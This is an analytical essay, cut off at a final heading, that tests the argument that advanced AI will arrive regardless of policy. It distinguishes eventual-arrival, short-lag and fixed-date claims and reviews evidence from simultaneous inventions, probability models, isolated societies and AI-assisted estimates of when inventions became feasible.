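# Does advanced AI arrive at roughly the same time whatever policy does? The argument that invention follows its prerequisites

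## What does the argument claim?

Supporters of the argument that invention follows its prerequisites hold that an invention becomes possible once certain earlier things exist, that somebody makes it soon afterwards, and that it matters little who does. Some writers have applied this idea to artificial intelligence. They conclude that advanced AI, meaning roughly systems able to do most or all of the work that people do, will come whatever governments and companies choose. This conclusion easily leads to the belief that policy cannot change the date. That belief matters in practice because many proposals for governing AI aim to gain time.

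*The future of AI is already written*, an October 2025 essay by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, gives one of the bluntest versions of the argument. It claims that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilization, to a first approximation. In its view, humanity is more like a stream running down into a valley than the ship's captain people like to imagine.

All three founded the company Mechanize, which launched in April 2025. It builds reinforcement-learning environments and sells them to the leading AI laboratories. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a grade, and adjusts to earn better grades. The environment is the simulated workplace where this happens, such as a software project with a fault to find. The company began with software engineering, and its long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work.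 Its launch statement, *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), put the pay of the world's workers at around $60 trillion a year and described that sum as the potential market. Besiroglu moved to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in August 2026, and Google has completed a deal to take on staff from the company, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). So the authors had a financial stake in full automation when they called it inevitable, and the essay ends with a job advertisement. This is a good reason to check the argument closely, though it doesn't make any premise false.

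People with different attitudes to AI share the conclusion. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the coming transition "turbulent and inevitable" in an essay about the dangers of powerful AI. According to Quartz's summary, he thinks the prize is so large that nobody in the race will reliably slow down. That argument relies only on competition, while Barnett and colleagues also rely on a theory of how invention works.

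### The argument, premise by premise

The essay is informal and its premises have no numbers. Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Technologies depend on earlier technologies, so people cannot invent things in any order they like.
2. Once the necessary earlier things exist, somebody makes the invention soon afterwards.
3. Where a technology offers a quick and very large economic or military advantage, attempts to prevent it fail.
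4. AI offers such an advantage, and AI that replaces workers offers more of it than AI that assists them.
5. Therefore AI that can do virtually every human job will arrive, whatever anyone chooses now.

The least controversial part of the argument is that technologies depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. Étienne Fortier-Dubois has assembled a timeline of more than 1,550 technologies and over 1,700 links between them. In the magazine Asterisk, he describes it as a directed acyclic graph, which is a network of arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point. Weather forecasting, for example, depended on the telegraph, because earlier reports travelled too slowly compared with the air masses they described for a forecast to arrive before the weather did.

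Many of the links on that timeline are weaker than this, however. Fortier-Dubois recorded a link wherever someone had described an invention as an improvement, application or consequence of an earlier one. By that rule the Colt revolver is an ancestor of the movie camera, because the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed its rotating mechanism in 1874 to photograph Venus crossing the sun, and later designers built on Janssen's device. Cinema would very likely have been possible without the revolver. The chart doesn't distinguish earlier inventions that were necessary for a later one from those that only inspired it, and only the necessary ones constrain what people can invent and when. Fortier-Dubois also warns that nobody can extrapolate from the chart to the next big technology.

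Barnett and colleagues support the premise that invention quickly follows its prerequisites by pointing to inventions that several people made independently at about the same time, and to similar technologies in societies that had no contact with each other. They also cite the language model GPT-4, which they estimate OpenAI trained about two years after enough computing power for it existed.

The authors limit their premise about advantage to technologies whose benefits are large, fast and impossible to get in another way. Nuclear weapons are their model case. They accept that regulation has held back nuclear power, but they say this is because coal, gas and other substitutes do nearly the same job for nearly the same price. They also accept that nobody has cloned a human being, which they explain by saying that cloning would take decades or centuries to pay off.

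The authors argue that AI belongs in that class because of its scale, and they use cleaning rooms as an example. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of people limits the number of clean rooms, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The authors apply the same reasoning to virtually every job and infer that any country refusing AI would quickly fall far behind. The comparison shows why firms would want a robot that works and costs less than a cleaner, but it doesn't show how soon robots will meet either condition.

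The essay also argues that full automation is desirable, chiefly because of the wealth and medical cures it would bring. The case for inevitability does not depend on this claim.

### The terms, with an hourglass

Making an hourglass requires sand, blown glass, and the idea that a steady flow can measure time. Each of these is a *prerequisite*, something that must exist before the invention can. Sand was always available, and the idea is at least as old as the Egyptian water clocks, which date back 3,500 years. Glassblowing came last, beginning in the Middle East about 2,000 years ago, so it was the *binding constraint*. It set the *feasibility date*, the date from which somebody could have made an hourglass.

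The earliest evidence that anybody did is an Italian painting from 1338, as Fortier-Dubois notes in Asterisk. The *lag* is the time between the feasibility date and the actual invention, here around 1,300 years.

Both dates behind that figure are uncertain. Older hourglasses may have left no trace. Early glassblowers may also have been unable to make a neck regular enough to keep time, at least at a price anyone would pay, which would make the true feasibility date later and the lag shorter. A feasibility date therefore means little without a stated standard of effort and cost, since an emperor's best craftsman may have been able to make a single hourglass centuries before an ordinary workshop could have sold them.

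For AI, much of the argument is about computing power. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations used to train a model. If a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause, the training compute is about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days.

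*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets developers get the same AI performance with less compute. It can bring a feasibility date forward without any new chips. If the computing power available to developers doubles every year, a method that halves the compute a model needs makes that model feasible one year sooner.

### Three claims about timing

The word "inevitable" can refer to three different claims. The *eventual-arrival claim* is that people will develop a technology sooner or later, whatever anyone chooses. The *short-lag claim* is that inventions appear soon after their prerequisites are in place. The *fixed-date claim* is that policy cannot much change when a technology arrives. A person can hold any one of these and doubt the others. Someone might think that human cloning is bound to happen eventually but that bans could delay it by two hundred years.

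Barnett and colleagues make the eventual-arrival claim that agents that fully replace human labor "will inevitably be created". They also make the short-lag claim, writing that technologies routinely "emerge soon after they become possible". Their conclusion hardly depends on the short-lag claim, because if a large enough advantage defeats every attempt at prevention, the technology eventually arrives whether the lag is two years or two hundred. The short-lag claim matters for the date, about which the essay is less definite.

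Some of the argument's language suggests a fixed date. The opening sentence lists "when" among the things people wrongly suppose they choose, and according to a later one, the order of discovery constrains both what people can develop and when. But the central thesis is that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in the same order and in the same way, "regardless of what choices we make now", with no mention of timing. Elsewhere the authors concede that the date can move. They write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable" and that the one real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to begin it. They urge readers to accelerate it, which would make no sense if the date were fixed. Their launch statement for the company had likewise set the aim of realising its vision "as soon as possible".

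So the essay does not defend the fixed-date claim, and parts of it contradict that claim. It does judge delay to be unimportant, as its word "only" implies. Keller's reply, *Water Above the Ocean*, disputes this judgement but grants much of the rest. Keller agrees that water runs downhill, but points out that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Keller thinks the British Empire, for example, was always going to break up. America left quickly, Canada and Australia left in slow stages, and Indian independence led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. All of these countries became independent, but how and how quickly they did so still shapes them. Keller adds that a faster transition to AI leaves society less time to adapt and prepare. If this is right, a ten-year delay could matter a great deal even if AI still arrived at the end of it.

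### The missing premise

Could someone get from the short-lag claim to the fixed-date claim? Not directly. The relation between the dates is simple:

invention date = feasibility date + lag

and the feasibility date is the date of whichever prerequisite comes last. A short lag ties the invention closely to its prerequisites. It leaves open when the prerequisites themselves arrive. Had some government held back the telegraph by ten years, useful weather forecasts would have come about ten years later, and the speed with which meteorologists took up the telegraph would have been no help.

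As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI system needs enough chips, available in 2030, suitable methods, available in 2027, and enough data, available in 2025. If the system appears one year after the last prerequisite arrives, it appears in 2031. Delaying the chips by four years would delay the system by four years, to 2035, but delaying the methods by two years would change nothing, because they would still arrive before the chips. If a subsidy brought the chips forward by five years, to 2025, the methods would arrive last and the system would appear in 2028, three years earlier. The effect of a policy therefore depends on which prerequisite it affects and when the others arrive.

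Policy has more influence over an invention's date when the lag between the prerequisites and the invention is short. If people make an invention as soon as they can, each year of delay in the last prerequisite delays the invention by a year. By contrast, delaying glassblowing by ten years would probably have made no difference to the hourglass, because for centuries afterward nobody was about to make one.

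The arrival date is therefore fixed only if policy can neither move the prerequisites nor lengthen the lag between them and the invention. A government might lengthen the lag, for example, by forbidding the last step once everything else is ready. A record of short lags is limited evidence that policy cannot do this, because governments were not trying to stop most of the inventions in it.

A defender might answer that prerequisites are technologies too, so they also follow quickly once their own prerequisites exist. Better chips, for example, need better machines to make them, which need better optics. This reply has some force for inventions but less for quantities, because the order in which technologies depend on each other does not determine how much anyone spends on producing them. A chip design exists once an engineer has worked it out, but a hundred thousand chips exist only after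 somebody has paid for factories and electricity.

The more promising defence is that if AI is worth as much as Barnett and colleagues believe, investors will pay for the chips as well, and will find ways around governments that obstruct them. That may be true, but it depends on the strength of particular governments and supply chains, and the essay contains little evidence on this. Most of its examples concern attempts to control a finished technology, such as printing or encryption. Britain's old ban on exporting industrial machinery comes closer to the control of a prerequisite. Barnett and colleagues report that the designs got out anyway, but don't estimate how much the ban delayed industrial development abroad.

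### Technological determinism

An older name for such views is technological determinism, which scholars often trace to the American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929). The name covers both the idea that technology develops by an internal logic, to which social and political choices add little, and the idea that technology shapes the society that uses it. Barnett and colleagues mainly defend the first idea. Keller, a self-described technodeterminist, has the second in mind, arguing that rice and wheat favour different kinds of community because rice needs shared irrigation and wheat suits family farms. Someone could accept Keller's point and still think that people can change how fast a technology comes.

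Most historians of technology reject determinism, and many of its critics stress that social circumstances help select which technologies people adopt. The short-lag claim could still be true, since inventions might follow quickly on their prerequisites because many people are searching for the same profitable things at once. In that case, though, the short lag depends on how a society rewards and funds its inventors, and a government can change both.

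### What would count as evidence

The eventual-arrival claim is the hardest of the three to refute, because its defenders can always say that a technology has not arrived yet. Barnett and colleagues say this about cloning, arguing that one human generation is too short a test. It would count against the claim if people had long been able to make a technology with a large, quick and irreplaceable advantage but had never made it. Failures of determined, well-enforced bans would support the claim, but even a long series of them would support it only for technologies like those in the series.

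Testing the short-lag claim requires a list of inventions chosen without regard to how quickly they appeared, with a feasibility date for each that does not depend on when it was invented. A historian who infers that the aeroplane became possible just before 1903 because it appeared in 1903 is reasoning in a circle, and will always find a short lag. The test also needs a rule for dating the invention itself. Fortier-Dubois, in Asterisk, gives three defensible dates for the light-emitting diode: 1927 for the first working version, 1962 for its reinvention and 1968 for the first practical displays. Depending on which date is used, the diode can support the short-lag claim or count against it. Many cases like the hourglass on a fair list would disprove the claim as a general rule, although it might still hold for modern industries with thousands of well-funded researchers.

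Testing the fixed-date claim requires comparisons. A technology's arrival on trend is weak evidence, because nobody can observe the same decades under a different policy. Better evidence comes from cases where governments tried hard to speed up or slow down a technology or its prerequisites, and where another country or a neighbouring field shows what would have happened otherwise. The claim gains support if such efforts usually left the date where it was. A single clear case of a ban or a crash programme moving an invention by ten years would refute it as a universal rule. For AI, the cases that matter most are those in which the policy acted on the binding constraint.

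## Do simultaneous inventions show that an invention was due?

Supporters of the short-lag claim rely heavily on *multiples*, inventions or discoveries that two or more people or groups made independently. If two strangers invent the same device in the same year, the device probably didn't depend on either of them. But multiples alone aren't enough to show that the device was due, meaning that its prerequisites had just been met and somebody was bound to invent it about then.

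In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of 148 multiples, which are discoveries or inventions made independently by more than one person. It includes calculus, oxygen, natural selection, the typewriter and the trolley car. At least six men claimed to have put an electric motor on a railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. In 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further, arguing that multiples are "in principle the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one" and that discoveries with a single finder are the ones that need explaining. The claim holds only "in principle" because most discoveries on record do have a single finder. Merton argued that other people would have made those discoveries too, but heard the news and stopped. According to the historian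 John Hedley Brooke, Merton took scientists' concern for priority as evidence, since they behave as if a rival were about to get there first.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, builds on both in *What Technology Wants*. He argues that a rerun of history would bring the same inventions in much the same order. He thinks the microphone, the laser and the transistor were bound to arrive, and to do so in roughly the era they did, although their particular circuits and materials were not inevitable.

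### Aluminium, the telephone and the jet engine

Barnett and colleagues give three pairs of inventors, and the aluminium pair is the clearest example. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found a way to extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, and passing an electric current through the solution. Neither knew of the other's work. Smelters still use the method. Ogburn and Thomas date Héroult's invention to 1887 and add a third claimant, Cowles, in 1885, though the Cowles process made aluminium alloys rather than the pure metal.

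The telephone is a more famous case but a less clear one. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a formal notice of an unfinished invention, for nearly the same design. According to Barnett and colleagues, the patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing that day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, but Kelly has Gray applying three hours before Bell. There were accusations of espionage, plagiarism and bribery on both sides, so we can't assume that the two inventions were independent. The shared date is also partly luck, because it depends on when two lawyers reached the patent office. Kelly credits Antonio Meucci with a device on the same principles in 1860. If Kelly is right, some sort of telephone was possible at least 16 years before Bell's patent.

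Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed jet engines in the 1930s. Barnett and colleagues report that von Ohain first ran his engine in March 1937 and Whittle in April, but Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) gives 1938 and 1939. Von Ohain's design was the first to fly, in 1939. The case for independence is weaker here than for aluminium, because Whittle filed a patent in 1930 and its text was public well before either engine ran, though writers usually call the two efforts independent.

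### How common are multiples?

Ogburn and Thomas listed only inventions that more than one person made independently, so their list can't show how common such inventions are. Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that several people can have the same idea. He looked for studies that also count single discoveries, and the rates of independent discovery he found are low.

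In a 1966 survey of American scientists, 1.2% said that somebody had already anticipated their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance of being anticipated at some point during a project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their results in a shared database before publication. Hill and Stein used these records to find that two teams had unknowingly worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases between 1999 and 2017. The figure for American patents is much lower. Until 2013 the patent office held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these from 1998 to 2014, equal to about 0.02% of the some 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period.

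Potter got a very different result. He took around 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions and checked each for rival inventors. In 105 cases, or 55%, somebody else had at least described a workable version or seriously tried to build one. In 72, or 38%, somebody else had succeeded or nearly succeeded. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries. The rate hardly changed over the period and varied little between electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions.

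Importance probably explains much of the difference, because more people look for things they expect to matter. Hill and Stein estimated in advance how many citations each protein would attract and found that the promising ones drew far more teams. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Fame also distorts the count, because historians have searched much harder for rivals to Edison than for rivals to the inventors of small improvements. Potter concedes that lesser inventions mostly go unrecorded.

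Many people already recognize that advanced AI would be important, so the higher rates of simultaneous invention are the better guide to it. Clancy thinks the fragile discoveries are those that look important only afterwards, because few people look for them, and if one gives up it may be a long time before another tries.

### What chance alone would produce

Even if multiples are common among important inventions, that doesn't show that important inventions always appear once they become possible. In 1963 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, compared discovery to blindfolded people picking apples. If a thousand people each reach for one of a thousand apples at random, many will reach for the same apple as someone else, and many apples will stay on the tree.

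The mathematics is short. Let *m* be the average number of independent finders per findable thing. If finders are many and each has only a small chance of hitting on any particular thing, the number of finders follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, unrelated events. The share of things with no finder is then e^−m, and the share with exactly one is m·e^−m. All the others have two or more. History records only the things that somebody found, so the share of recorded discoveries that are multiples is

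(1 − e^−m − m·e^−m) / (1 − e^−m)

With *m* = 1, as in the orchard, 368 of 1,000 apples have no finder, 368 have one and 264 have several. Someone looking only at the 632 picked apples would find that 42% were multiples.

| Average finders per thing (*m*) | Never found | Found once | Found more than once | Multiples as a share of discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
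| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |

Even when more than two thirds of discoveries are multiples, searchers miss one findable thing in seven. Potter's 38% corresponds to an *m* of about 0.9, with 41% of things unfound. The 2.5% that Clancy derives for scientific projects corresponds to the top row. "Never found" here means not found during the period in question. Somebody may still find the missed things later, so the missed share is consistent with the eventual-arrival claim, but it does mean that a high rate of multiples doesn't prove that lags are short.

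In the model, every apple is equally easy to reach. Dropping that assumption makes the problem worse. Suppose half of all findable things are obvious, with an average of three finders each, and half are obscure, with an average of 0.1. Multiples then make up 77% of all discoveries, yet 48% of findable things go unfound.

The psychologist Dean Simonton combined the Ogburn and Thomas list with several others to make 1,546 cases, and counted how many had two finders, three finders and so on. According to Kelly, the counts followed a Poisson curve, which he takes to mean that inventors are interchangeable and their inventions inevitable. He can reasonably infer that inventors are interchangeable, but not that their inventions are inevitable, because a Poisson process with a modest average leaves many possible inventions without a finder. The fit also rests on lists of multiples, so the number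 of inventions with no finder is extrapolated from the shape of the curve.

Real searchers also talk to each other, and the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a version of the model in which each discovery lowers the chance of a repeat because word gets around. A blog post on mathematical proofs, *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), includes the delay before word spreads. It counts a second proof as independent only if it arrives before news of the first has spread. Take a theorem that other mathematicians would prove at an average rate of once in ten years. If news takes five years to spread, the chance of a second independent proof is 1 − e^−0.5, or 39%. If news takes six months, it is 1 − e^−0.05, or 5%. Had the first proof not been found, the average wait for another would be ten years in either case. The rate of multiples therefore depends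 on how fast news spreads as well as on the state of knowledge.

Kelly reports that Simonton also found the time between the first and last discovery of a multiple has shrunk over the centuries. Faster searching would cause that, but so would faster news, because someone who reads about an invention within a week can't independently reinvent it ten years later.

### What the gap between finders measures

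The time between the first discovery and the second independent one is an estimate of how much later the invention would have come without the first finder. Without Hall, the world would have had Héroult's aluminium process within about a year. For relativity, Kelly quotes Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, who thought somebody else would have worked it out, "but not for at least ten years or more".

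Two people can invent the same thing at nearly the same time but long after it became feasible, so a short gap between them doesn't imply a short lag. If a second Italian had made an hourglass in 1339, a year after the painting that first shows one, the gap would be one year, but the lag would still be around 1,300 years.

Ogburn and Thomas list four discoverers of the basic laws of heredity: Gregor Mendel in 1865, and Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak in 1900. If Mendel's paper had been lost, historians would see three people reaching the same result in the same year and might well conclude that it had only just become possible. Mendel's work shows that it had been possible for at least 35 years. Measuring the lag between when an invention becomes possible and when someone makes it therefore requires separate evidence of when it became possible, which some researchers have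 tried to assemble for many inventions.

Recorded gaps also run short on average, because when the second finder would have needed thirty years, news of the first discovery nearly always arrives sooner, the search stops and no gap is recorded. Clancy avoids this problem by starting from the chance of losing a race to publish. If somebody else has a constant 2–3% chance each year of publishing a given idea, the probability that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. For an important idea with a 10% yearly chance, that probability is 12% and the average wait is ten years. That is short compared with the wait for the hourglass, but long for anyone trying to prepare for advanced AI. Clancy notes that the constant rate is an assumption. A missed idea might become easier to find as surrounding knowledge fills in, or the field might move on without it.

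The gap between simultaneous inventions is the right number for a company wondering what its own restraint would achieve, which is why the time rivals needed to match GPT-4 is relevant. But a government that restricts a technology affects many inventors at once, and perhaps something they all need, so the gap can understate the delay it would cause. Hall and Héroult both depended on a strong supply of electric current. If dynamos had come ten years later, both men might have been late, and the gap between them could still have been a year or less.

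### When are two inventions the same?

The number of multiples depends on how alike two inventions must be to count as the same. Potter used three definitions, and the share of multiples fell from 55% to 38% when he left out descriptions and failed attempts. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, patented a transistor-like device in 1926, but he almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time. His patent is evidence that somebody would have had the idea without Bell Labs, where a team built the transistor in the late 1940s, but not that anyone could have made one in 1926.

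Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, faced the same problem with scientific papers. He identified 10,927 pairs of papers that other scientists regularly cite side by side for the same finding. As INSEAD Knowledge reports, he published four measures of how similar the papers in each pair are, including in wording and date, and let users decide how similar two papers must be to count as twins.

The inventor Danny Hillis described invention to Kelly as a funnel. Tens of thousands of people may think of a possibility at the same time. Fewer than one in ten of them imagine how to do it, a tenth of those work out the details, and a tenth of those get a design to work for long. Usually only one gets the invention adopted. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, but far fewer people invented a lamp that customers could buy and plug into a working electrical system.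 The more loosely we define an invention, the more multiples we find. "Advanced AI" is a very loose description, and many people thought of a machine that could do all human work long before anyone could build one.

The quarrel over calculus shows how hard it can be to judge whether two discoveries are the same and whether they were independent, even while the discoverers are alive. Ogburn and Thomas date Isaac Newton's version to 1671 and Gottfried Leibniz's to 1676. The two men exchanged information about their systems in the 1670s, and in 1687 Newton apparently accepted that Leibniz had found calculus independently. In 1699 a Swiss mathematician suggested to the Royal Society that Leibniz had borrowed it from Newton. Leibniz replied in 1705 with an anonymous review implying that Newton had adapted Leibniz's work. In 1712 the Royal Society appointed a committee to examine the documents,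 and then published a report, which Newton himself had written, asserting Newton's priority.

Historians now accept that Newton and Leibniz worked independently. But their methods differed, and Kelly notes that mathematicians harmonized them only over time. Someone compiling a list of simultaneous discoveries could include calculus as one discovery made twice within five years, or leave it out because the two methods were different. Someone who trusted the report of 1712 would also have left it out, but because they believed one man had copied the other.

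### When news stops travelling

Merton's idea that single discoveries are interrupted multiples can be tested on a group cut off from news of discoveries made elsewhere. If he was right, the group should make those discoveries itself.

The First World War divided scientists into two camps. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger in which citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to their prewar share. The titles of papers from the two sides also became less similar with each year of fighting. If a strong form of Merton's view were right, the two communities would have continued along parallel lines instead of drifting apart. This evidence is limited, though, because titles show topics rather than results and the war lasted only four years.

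The Cold War interrupted contact between American and Soviet researchers for longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact resumed, he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet researchers had already done a great deal of work on such problems. George Borjas and Kirk Doran describe whole subfields that were strong in Moscow and weak in the United States. But judging by the number of papers and citations, the arrival of Soviet mathematics did not clearly transform American mathematics as a whole. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or that both sides had found them independently.

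Wartime nuclear research supports Merton more strongly. War and official secrecy kept teams in several countries apart, yet six of them independently worked out the four-factor formula, which tells physicists whether a nuclear chain reaction can keep itself going. This is stronger evidence for a short lag than the telephone is, because the date of a key prerequisite is known independently. All the teams started from the discovery of nuclear fission, announced in early 1939, and had the formula within a few years. But the technology did not arrive everywhere at the same time. According to the historian Spencer Weart, whose work Kelly reports, four of the six teams treated the formula as mere theory, two built it into their experiments, and one of those two made a bomb.

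### Societies that never met

The peoples of the Americas and those of Europe, Africa and Asia had almost no contact for more than 10,000 years, so comparing them is the closest we can come to running history twice. Barnett and colleagues stress how much the Spanish recognized when they reached Mexico in 1519, including the Aztecs' irrigated fields, grid-plan cities, currency, tax officials and professional army. They conclude that a given problem often has only one efficient solution.

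Kelly tried to measure the resemblance. The archaeologist John Troeng had catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia, 22 of which also arose in the Americas. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which they appeared in each region. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the first three regions scored 0.93 and all four scored 0.85.

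These are high scores, but the catalogue contains only innovations that at least three regions shared. It leaves out inventions unique to one region, so it cannot show how often societies converge. People also moved and traded between Africa, Europe and Asia throughout prehistory, so it is hard to establish that inventions there were independent. Some of the order is also logically necessary, since sewing cloth requires knowing how to sew. For the timing of inventions, the main limitation is that Kelly's scores compare order and ignore dates, so they would be the same if every American invention had come 3,000 years later.

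The real dates are often that far apart. Sam Kean's *bonus notes* to his popular science writing put the beginning of written language about 5,500 years ago. The oldest writing found in Mesoamerica, the region that includes central Mexico and the Maya lands, comes from the first millennium BC, at least 2,500 years later. The anthropology magazine SAPIENS reports that no civilization in South America invented graphical writing in more than 10,000 years of settlement. The Incas kept their records on bundles of knotted cord called khipus. The dates for copper smelting are also far apart. People in southeastern Europe and western Asia smelted copper by about 5000 BC, and the earliest clear signs of smelting in the Andes are roughly 4,000 years younger.

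People reached the Americas late and had different plants and animals to work with, so the prerequisites for an invention may have arrived later there. A gap of this kind is not a lag between prerequisites and invention. The wheel is a harder case for the short-lag claim. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small figures, which many writers take to be toys, so the idea was plainly available, but nobody built a cart. Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, emphasizes this case in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues. He notes that the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but used no vehicles on them.

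The usual reply is that local conditions made wheels useless. Mesoamerica had no horses or oxen to pull a cart, and much of the ground was wet. Macmillan's history textbook *Trade and Technology* treats the absence of wheeled transport as an adaptation to these conditions, not a failure. Drago answers that people can push handcarts and barrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs. The Zero Waste Institute's *1491, The Book, by Charles Mann*, a page on Mann's history of the Americas before Columbus, adds that mud cannot explain why no Mesoamerican society used a wheel to shape pots or grind maize. It also notes that Egypt took up the wheel some 2,000 years after Mesopotamia, despite close contact between the two.

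The appeal to local conditions is reasonable, since a cart is less useful without an animal to pull it and the date an invention becomes feasible depends on cost. But a defender has to say in advance which conditions an invention needs, or its absence could never count against the claim. Drago makes this objection, calling the position of Barnett and colleagues unfalsifiable. The objection fits their account of timing better than their account of bans, where they name the kind of technology they mean. Some of Drago's other cases are weaker than the wheel. He cites the loss of Roman concrete for nearly two millennia and the Greek astronomical computer of the second century BC, which had no equal until at least the fourteenth century. These cases show that people can lose a technology or leave it undeveloped, but not how long the first invention took.

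In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas collects examples of societies that took other routes. Cahokia, a city on the Mississippi, had a large, hierarchical society without writing, and Pacific islanders navigated with charts made of sticks. Determinists often dismiss such societies as not properly technological. Maas considers possible tests for that label, including monuments, military survival and a contribution to the industrial revolution, and finds none that draws a defensible line. The last test is the most serious, but historians disagree about whether coal, population, printing or culture mattered most to industrialization, so nobody knows which earlier inventions it required. Maas also points out that wood rots and burns, so the archaeological record favours societies that built in stone and may make the past look more uniform than it was.

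Maas grants that recent societies are probably better evidence about modern innovation than ancient ones. A Mesoamerican potter had few colleagues, no research budget and no patent to win, so we can infer little from a 2,000-year delay there about a field with thousands of paid researchers. That weakens both the wheel as evidence against short lags today and the Aztec street grid as evidence for them. Modern AI laboratories read the same papers and buy many of the same chips, so even if many of them reach a result in the same year, they count as one historical case rather than several independent ones.

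## How long do inventions wait after they become possible?

Historians can usually find the year an invention was made, but no document records the year it first became possible. In *How long do we wait for new inventions?* (2026), Brian Potter tried to estimate that date for roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 that he had already checked for rival inventors. He asked Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model made by Anthropic, how early each could have been made.

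Potter asked Claude to imagine a team with five years and a workshop of the period, and to judge when that team could have built a working example of each invention. Claude estimated two dates for each. The *earliest plausible date* is when the team might first have succeeded, and the *straightforward date* is when several teams would have been converging on the invention. For the aeroplane, Claude put the earliest plausible date in the late 1880s and the straightforward date between 1895 and 1903. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, so the lag was about 15 years from the earliest plausible date and at most eight or nine from the straightforward date.

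Claude's answers yielded dates for 166 of the inventions. A check on a sample of 20 found about 97% of the checkable claims accurate.

| What Potter compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Made within 50 years of the earliest plausible date | 64% |
| Made within 50 years of the straightforward date | 90% |
| Made within 10 years of the straightforward date | more than half |
| Average gap of more than 100 years | 18% |
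| Inventions after 1900 made within 10 years of the straightforward date | 75% of 60 |

The economist Alex Tabarrok discussed these results in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) and concluded that most useful technologies "tend to be invented quite quickly once they are possible", which he found reassuring. This is a fair description if we count from the straightforward dates, but about 60 of the 166 inventions came more than 50 years after their earliest plausible dates. The 18% figure for very long gaps also depends heavily on which dates we use. Only one invention in ten came more than 50 years after its straightforward date, so at least 8% of the total must have a long average gap because of the earlier date.

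The twentieth-century inventions had shorter lags. Forty-five of the 60 appeared within ten years of the straightforward date. If the share for the whole list was, say, 55%, which fits "more than half", the share for the older inventions was only about 44%. This gives some support to the idea that organized research shortens lags, and it is the part of Potter's study most relevant to AI.

### How far to trust the dates

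Claude's training data include the date of the Wrights' flight and a century of explanations of its timing, and no instruction can remove them. Claude's range for the straightforward date ends in the year they flew. That range may be right, but anyone who worked backwards from the answer would give the same one. If hindsight moves the estimates closer to the true dates, the estimated lags will be too short.

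Claude seems to get checkable facts, such as what a steam engine weighed in 1885, right nearly every time. That accuracy doesn't help much in judging whether five years would have been enough to turn that engine into an aeroplane, which nobody can look up. Marginal Revolution notes that Potter has put the full prompt and Claude's answers online, so other people can at least repeat the exercise. It would be useful to ask several historians the same question and compare their dates.

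The standard of a "working example" probably biases the lags in the opposite direction. A good workshop can make a single lamp that glows long before any factory can make lamps worth buying, but historians tend to date an invention from the version people could use. In his earlier article, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter noted that many of the incandescent lamps before Edison's worked but were impractical. A lag measured from when someone could have made the first working lamp to when someone made the first practical one therefore includes the years of improvement in between.

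The definition of the straightforward date is a more serious problem. If several teams are converging on an invention, one of them will normally get there soon, so the gap after that date is short almost by definition. The 90% figure mostly shows that Claude's view of when teams would converge agrees with when they did. The earliest plausible date provides a better test of the short-lag claim. 64% of inventions came within 50 years of that date, and 50 years is already a generous reading of "soon".

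Small changes to the question can also move a feasibility date by centuries. Isegoria's blog post *Every physical element of Edison's 1877 tinfoil phonograph was within reach* (2025) quotes ChatGPT's answer to a similar question, which was how early somebody could have built a phonograph if they had understood the principles. ChatGPT pointed to a screw-cutting lathe in a drawing of 1483, which could have moved a stylus slowly along a turning cylinder, and to beeswax, which was soft enough to take the groove. On that reckoning, the phonograph was possible nearly 400 years before Edison built it. But the question assumes that the craftsman already knows a groove can store sound, and that knowledge was the most important thing Edison had. A craftsman who had to discover this as well would have needed longer, though nobody knows how much.

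### When the clock starts

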